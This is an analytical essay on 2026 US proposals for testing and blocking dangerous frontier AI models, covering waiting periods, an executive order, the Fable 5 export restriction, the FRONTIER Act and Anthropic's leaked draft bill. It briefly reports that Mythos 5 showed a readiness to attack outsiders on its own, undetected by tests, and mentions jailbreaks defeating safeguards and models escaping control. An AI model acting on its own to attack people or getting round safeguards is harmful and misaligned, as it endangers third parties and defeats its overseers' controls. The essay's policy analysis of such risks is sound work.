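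In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026). Research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can keep improving its methods while it waits to train.

The 14-day wait could matter more. The group expects that if Anthropic kept to it while AI was taking over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. For the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, the group estimates delays of about two months for AI research and 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work.

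Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate how long waiting periods would delay superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability. They estimated a delay of 37 days for a 14-day wait and 126 days for a 60-day wait. The effect is modest because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

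These forecasts depend on assumptions about how fast AI will speed up its own development, which nobody has observed. In all of them, though, waits of this length gain only weeks or months. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement took off, so the waits would total 84 days. Lifland welcomes the wait as practice but would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China.

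Amodei said the training delay was meant to improve security and alignment before the new weights existed, and counting only the days of lost progress ignores that benefit. If six weeks of work halved the chance of theft, the delay would be worthwhile even if it postponed dangerous capabilities by only three days. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers to alignment and safety. But the delay has a fixed length, while an if-then commitment would make the restart depend on what the work achieved. If the protections are not ready in January, the company will have to decide whether to wait longer.

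### When a constrained model is safer than a certified one

A regulator may have to choose between allowing a model with a known danger behind safeguards and allowing only models that have passed its tests. Let f be the share of attackers who get past the safeguards on the dangerous model, and let m be the chance that a certified model has an equally serious danger that the tests missed. If 100 attackers try each model, then on average the constrained model helps

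100 × f

of them and the certified model helps 100 × m. With f at 5% and m at 10%, the constrained model helps five attackers and the certified one ten. If the tests were good enough to bring m down to 2%, the certified model would be safer.

The answer changes when a single success is enough to cause a catastrophe. If each of the 100 attackers independently has a 5% chance of getting past the safeguards, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. The certified model has only a 10% chance of helping anyone. To match it, the safeguards would have to stop all but about one attacker in 950. Such safeguards are therefore much better suited to preventing fraud and most hacking, where the damage grows with the number of successful attackers, than to preventing a model from helping someone start a pandemic. Real attackers share their methods, so their results are not independent,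 and the outcome may depend on whether the developer finds a universal jailbreak before they do.

A company that knows about a danger can watch for it, pay people to attack its filters, and repair them, while a company whose model was certified safe may not be looking. But if that company hosts the model itself and monitors how people use it, it can still add safeguards when the danger is discovered. If that happens after three months and the 100 attackers are spread evenly over a year, a dangerous certified model helps about 25 of them. With m at 10%, certified models help an average of 2.5 attackers each, fewer than the five helped by the constrained model. If the company has published the weights, it can't add safeguards to the copies people have already downloaded.

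A model can also be constrained for one danger while another goes undetected. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 because people might misuse its hacking skills, but its tests had missed the model's readiness to attack outsiders on its own. A biology filter would not have prevented such attacks. Limiting access to vetted organisations at least reduced the number of places where they could happen, so broad constraints give some protection against dangers that nobody has identified.

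## Who may stop a release in the United States, and on what proof

Anthropic chose nearly all of the constraints on its 2026 models itself. The exception was the export restriction that the federal government imposed on Fable 5 in June. The government acted without any law written for stopping the release of an AI model, ten days after President Trump had ordered a voluntary system for reviewing such models. Members of Congress, think tanks and Anthropic all proposed replacements for this improvised system. Most of the proposals would have outsiders test the most capable models and give someone the power to block a dangerous one. They differ over who must prove what, and whether the model stays on sale in the meantime.

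### The June order and the federal tests

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It deals with only one dangerous capability, advanced hacking. The order gave security agencies 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for hacking ability and to decide at what level a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes the determination.

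The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" who get the model early to protect critical infrastructure. The government gets access before these partners do, so the public may wait longer than 30 days. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14.

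The order does not provide for the government to approve or reject the model at the end of this period, and the developer may release it whatever the tests find.

Under the order, nothing in the section on frontier models "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. Officials therefore cannot use that section as the legal basis for a licence, but the clause does not prevent Congress from creating one or limit officials' powers under other laws. Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, goes further than this wording when it states that the order "prohibits" such a requirement.

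The administration had finalised the framework by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The White House planned to discuss it with companies the next day, but the official who confirmed this gave no details of its contents. Some secrecy is reasonable, because classified benchmarks are harder to game. But without a published threshold, the public cannot tell whether officials apply the same threshold to every company.

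Developers can also submit models voluntarily to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small for systematic testing. By November the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. That month the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by PBS News (*AP sources*, 2026), that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. An informal reporting line is not evidence that anyone has changed a test result, but it would matter much more if Congress made the centre's findings grounds for blocking a model, because the White House could then influence which companies' products reached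 the market.

### How the government restricted Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and the government issued an export control directive three days later. According to Sexton, the government acted after Amazon reported a jailbreak found by its researchers to officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. The directive barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States, so Anthropic suspended both models for everyone.

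According to the Cato Institute, Anthropic said it had tested the model with government officials and received assurances that the model was safe. The institute adds that the government based its directive on verbal evidence, with no report of an expert-led evaluation. The administration lifted the restriction some weeks later, after private talks with the company, without explaining the decision or saying which changes had made the model safe.

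The episode fits neither approval regulation nor a threshold approach, because Anthropic had no stated level of safety to meet and the government did not have to show that Fable 5 had reached a stated level of danger. Without either standard, it is hard to judge whether the officials were right. If they were concerned about how much danger the jailbreak added, their case was weak, at least by Anthropic's account, because less capable models could find the same flaws. If any jailbreak was enough to justify a restriction, they should have restricted every leading model, since the UK's AI Security Institute had broken the safeguards of every system it had tested.

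Sexton notes that the government treated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 very differently, although its capabilities were similar. Sexton asks whether the administration was predisposed to punish Anthropic after the company broke with the Department of War. The difference is a reason for suspicion but does not prove a motive. OpenAI also faced some pressure, and delayed its next model, GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request.

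### Mandatory vetting or undefined discretion

Sexton proposes a mandatory review before every frontier release. An independent evaluator would have to answer "Is this model safe to release?", and a model that failed could not be sold. This is nearly pure approval regulation. Sexton argues that it would not give the government a new veto over releases because the White House already has one in practice. Decisions to block or release a model would expire after a set time and be reversible where possible, and trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get new models first.

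Either CAISI or licensed private auditors could run the reviews. CAISI could use classified information more easily, but government agencies can take years to decide, while developers release models every few months. A president could also interfere, as in the Fable 5 case. Private auditors might be faster and harder for the White House to influence, but the companies they audit would pay them, which could lead them to approve models without real scrutiny. In either case, Sexton wants Congress to give CAISI at least $100 million a year.

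Sexton sensibly acknowledges in the memo that calling a model safe is "an assessment, not a scientific fact", but does not specify what evidence would establish that a model is safe, or what should happen when the reviewers cannot tell. The second question matters most in practice, because tests of the most capable models are often inconclusive.

The Cato Institute opposes an FDA for AI, which it expects to be slow to adapt and open to capture and political pressure, but it argues that the current system may be worse. A formal agency has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, publish its reasons and hear appeals, within limits set by Congress. The White House has none of these constraints when it uses export controls, so the institute describes the voluntary tests as "a licensing system in disguise".

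The institute also accuses the FDA of imposing politically motivated extra reviews on drugs, so by its own account a formal process does not prevent abuse. The better argument for such a process is that published reasons make abuse easier to detect and challenge. The institute claims that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation, but this fits the Fable 5 case poorly, since Anthropic had cooperated and the government restricted its model anyway. The case suggests that cooperating gives a company little protection when nobody has defined what counts as passing.

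Sexton and the Cato Institute both want Congress to replace this discretion with a statute. They disagree about what the statute should contain, since the institute would limit it to significant risks and wants industry to keep leading AI development.

### Amodei's aviation analogy

In June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also proposed a statute. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains that the company had backed only transparency laws until then because nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, but that Mythos Preview's hacking skill had changed that. He compares AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, and wants regulation modelled on agencies such as the FAA. Developers would have to put their models through testing and auditing, and the government would block or reverse the release of any that did not meet "high standards of safety".

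That sentence describes certification, but the proposal Amodei goes on to make would not require it. Outside assessors would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block a model if it determined, in light of the assessment, that the model presented "unacceptable risks". Otherwise the tested model could go on sale, whereas an airliner without a type certificate cannot carry passengers even if nobody has found a fault in it.

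Amodei accepts that stricter rules may become necessary, perhaps soon, if the most powerful systems come to resemble nuclear weapons material more than aircraft. He does not want to write them yet, because laws written before a danger is clear can miss the most important risks.

Under the Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic published alongside the essay, developers would publish a safety framework, a risk report at least every six months, and, for each substantially more capable release, a system card describing the model's tests and capabilities. They would report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Starting six months after the law passed, they would also have to hire evaluators with no financial interest in them. The evaluators would see unredacted reports, question the company, and publish a judgement on whether its risk assessment was sound.

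A company that chooses its own evaluator may choose a lenient one. Anthropic suggests that the government could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their reasoning, then assign highly rated ones at random in high-stakes cases. It also suggests exploring licences for evaluators, and would like a government agency to eventually be able to do the evaluations itself.

Each year a developer would have to certify that it had followed its own safety framework. The certificate would cover only the company's conduct, so a developer could sign it honestly while selling a dangerous model if its framework was weak enough to allow that.

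Anthropic offers several ways to design the power to block a model. In the main one, an agency could act on four violations:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or had an interest in the result.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
4. The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards.

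Under Anthropic's scheme, the government would not have to show any danger for the first three. The developer would carry part of the burden of proof, because the government could prohibit it from deploying further covered models until it supplied the missing evidence. The fourth requires a finding of danger. If a qualified evaluator had full access to a model and still could not tell whether it was dangerous, there would be no violation, and the model would stay on sale.

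Anthropic also suggests an optional rule against overreach that would bar the regulator from acting on its own assessment of risk. This would make it harder for officials to invent a danger to punish a company. But if an intelligence agency learned of a danger that the developer and its evaluator had both missed, the regulator could not use that knowledge to block the model.

### The FRONTIER Act

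Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that it went to two committees the same day. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the previous three years.

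Each of these companies would have to hire an *independent verification organisation* (IVO), a private auditor licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The IVO would continually assess whether the company had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", and report at least every six months. The bill defines acceptable mitigation as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of each. An IVO could lose its licence if models it had verified fell short of this standard, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

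A developer would not need its IVO's approval to release a model, although licences, verification and a general standard of acceptability all suggest certification. If the IVO found the company's precautions inadequate, it would recommend corrections, and the company would have 14 days to describe what it had done or would do about them. The section on IVOs sets fines of up to $1 million a day for failures such as denying the IVO access or not responding to its report, but none for inadequate mitigation itself. The Under Secretary's later rules could specify when corrections are mandatory. Sexton objects that the bill never requires anyone to decide, before a model reaches the public, whether to block it.

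Blocking a model requires a more serious finding. The Secretary of Commerce must conclude that developing, deploying or internally using the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined by the same threshold as in California's law, 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. An IVO that finds such a risk must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary can act without a referral.

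The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination, not a technical assessment. If the danger is too imminent to allow delay, the Secretary need not give notice. The order takes effect when the developer receives it and normally also covers versions that anyone makes by changing the model's weights. It expires after 45 days unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order.

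The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. A provisional order lapses after 45 days or seven days after the decision, whichever comes first. If the developer requests a hearing on the first day, the order will lapse or become final by day 37. If it waits until the tenth day, the decision may not come until day 40, and the 45-day limit then applies. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary must make a new finding to renew it.

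The government bears the burden of proof at the hearing, but it also decides whether it has met that burden, because the Secretary or an officer the Secretary chooses conducts the hearing. Except for constitutional claims, the developer cannot go to court until there is a final order. A federal court in Washington can then overturn the order only on limited grounds, for example if it is arbitrary or unlawful. A developer whose model was harmless could therefore lose more than a month of sales before any judge heard the case.

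The bill would also limit the kind of discretion the White House used against Fable 5. An emergency order would become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. However, officials who cited a different reason, such as ordinary export policy, might still be able to use other powers.

The compute threshold leaves another gap. According to Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The Secretary could not start an emergency order against such a model, however dangerous, and the limit on presidential discretion would not protect it either. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it.

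The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier models as targets of the bill's clause on state law. States could no longer impose new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The bill also expressly bars states from requiring certification or other approval before release. It would thus prevent states from adopting approval regulation for these risks, but would not adopt it federally. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, and protect children from it.

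### The Senate negotiations

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that three senators were drafting their own bill in September: John Thune, the majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the commerce committee; and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks. The bill would place a duty of care on developers, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

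This could give the government more power than the FRONTIER Act, because a model may be unsafe without posing an imminent danger. The company would also have to start the court case. But the senators had not published any text and were still discussing how much power to give the government. Depending on the final wording, "unsafe" could mean that testers had found a danger, as in a threshold approach, or that the developer had failed to rule one out, as in certification. The negotiators also disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted any agreement to require developers to work with government experts on testing and verification.

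### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The 37-page draft does not name the company and leaves some penalties blank (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*). It covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and requires outside evaluations every 180 days.

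To have a model suspended, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The threshold would again be 50 casualties or $1 billion, and the harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The court could suspend the model for an initial 45 days.

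The FRONTIER Act also requires an imminent catastrophic risk and sets an initial period of 45 days. The main difference is that the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary stop the model first and defend the decision afterwards, while Anthropic's draft keeps the model available until a judge agrees to stop it.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) sets out the critics' case. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge could still consider that harm, but only the developer's lawyers could point to an explicit instruction supporting their argument.

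Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and certify their own qualifications. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. The Commerce Department could not set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe, so Congress would have to pass another law to make any later improvement.

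The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin therefore argued that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model. That argument is strong for state courts but weaker for the federal government, which would gain a new way to get a court order.

Hashim thinks the draft is better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. But he also thinks it reflects the fears of a company that the government has already targeted. Those fears are understandable given the Fable 5 directive, but the FRONTIER Act addresses the same danger by letting the government act quickly while imposing time limits and requiring written reasons.

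TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported that an Anthropic spokesperson first defended the draft as containing "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) quotes at length a later, longer reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team. Cimino said the draft put the June framework into legal language but did not include everything Anthropic would ultimately like to see in law. He compared the court procedure to those for urgent workplace and chemical dangers. He argued that the power to stop a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse, but that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used".

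Mowshowitz replied that workplace dangers are ordinary risks, whereas a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He thought officials should take a model down before arguing about it, under a formal procedure that the developer can quickly challenge. He pointed out that even workplace regulators can get a temporary court order without notifying the employer. He also thought a lenient evaluator would leave officials with little to show a judge, because the evaluator may be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

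Cimino promised to revise the clause on state law, which he called "not precise enough". The new version would make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down its models. He also thought it was probably time to reconsider the 50-casualty threshold, which Anthropic had taken from California law. He offered only further discussion of the court procedure.

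Cimino also said the draft would not replace export controls or other national security powers. Stanciuc, citing Politico, reports that it would bar other agencies and officials from suspending a model. Both statements can be true if the bar covers only suspensions based on catastrophic risk. But a future administration could then repeat the Fable 5 directive by giving a different reason. Anthropic would then have slowed the public procedure without preventing the informal one.

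The June framework supports only part of the draft. It lists court enforcement as an option, but it also suggests temporary emergency restrictions that would take effect immediately and end if a court did not uphold them. It opposes overriding state law unless the federal regime is at least as strong as the framework's own strongest measures. A law that let evaluators vouch for themselves would probably not meet that standard.

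### How the proposals compare

| | Anthropic's framework, June | FRONTIER Act, July | Senate draft, September | Anthropic's leaked draft, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | Missing or inadequate evaluations, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | A judgement that the model is unsafe | Foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk |
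| Who evaluates | Outside evaluators; a government licence is one option | Private auditors with a licence from the Commerce Department | In dispute | Outside evaluators who register with the Commerce Department but need no licence |
| Who decides | An agency, or a court at its request | The Commerce Secretary, with later review by a court | The government; the company can challenge it in court | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
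| If the evidence is inconclusive | The model stays available, provided the evaluation was adequate | The model stays available, except during a provisional order | Not settled | The model stays available |
| Remedy | Fines, a ban on further models, or limits on existing ones in extreme cases | Suspension or restriction for up to 45 days, then for renewable periods of 90 | Blocking the release | Suspension, at first for 45 days |
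| State law | Congress overrides it only where a strong federal law replaces it | Overrides new duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Overrides state AI laws | As in the FRONTIER Act, and also bars states from suspending models; revision promised |

Amodei's essay, Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act use the language of certification, referring to aircraft, annual certificates and licensed verifiers. Yet all three let a model stay on the market when an adequate evaluation is inconclusive. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill also leaves certification for a later plan. Of these proposals, only Sexton's clearly makes each release depend on a judgement that the model is safe.

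### How much proof an emergency order needs

None of the published texts states how likely a catastrophe must be before officials or judges can stop a model. The FRONTIER Act requires a "foreseeable and material" risk that is "present or impending". One judge might consider a 2% chance of disaster material, while another might require disaster to be likely.

The right standard depends on the costs of both kinds of error. Suppose that a 45-day suspension costs society $1.5 billion and would avert a possible loss of $200 billion. It is worthwhile if the probability of the loss is above

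1.5 / 200 = 0.0075

or 0.75%. A judge who demanded proof that the catastrophe was more likely than not would refuse every order between 0.75% and 50%, although all of those orders would be worthwhile on average.

But if officials suspended models at a probability of exactly 0.75%, about 132 out of 133 suspensions would stop a model that would have done no harm. Developers would see a long series of false alarms, and a hostile administration could hide a political decision among them. This is the best argument for letting a judge decide quickly. It is a weaker argument for making the government prove its case before it suspends a model, because a short suspension is much easier to reverse than a pandemic.

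Timing matters as much as the standard of proof. The FRONTIER Act requires a developer to publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks before or when it deploys the model, so officials might first see the report on the day of release. For the largest companies, the IVO could give earlier warning, but a company with $3 billion in revenue would need no IVO, only an annual audit of whether it followed its own framework. If that company published the weights of a dangerous model, the Secretary could issue an emergency order the same day, but people would already have copies.
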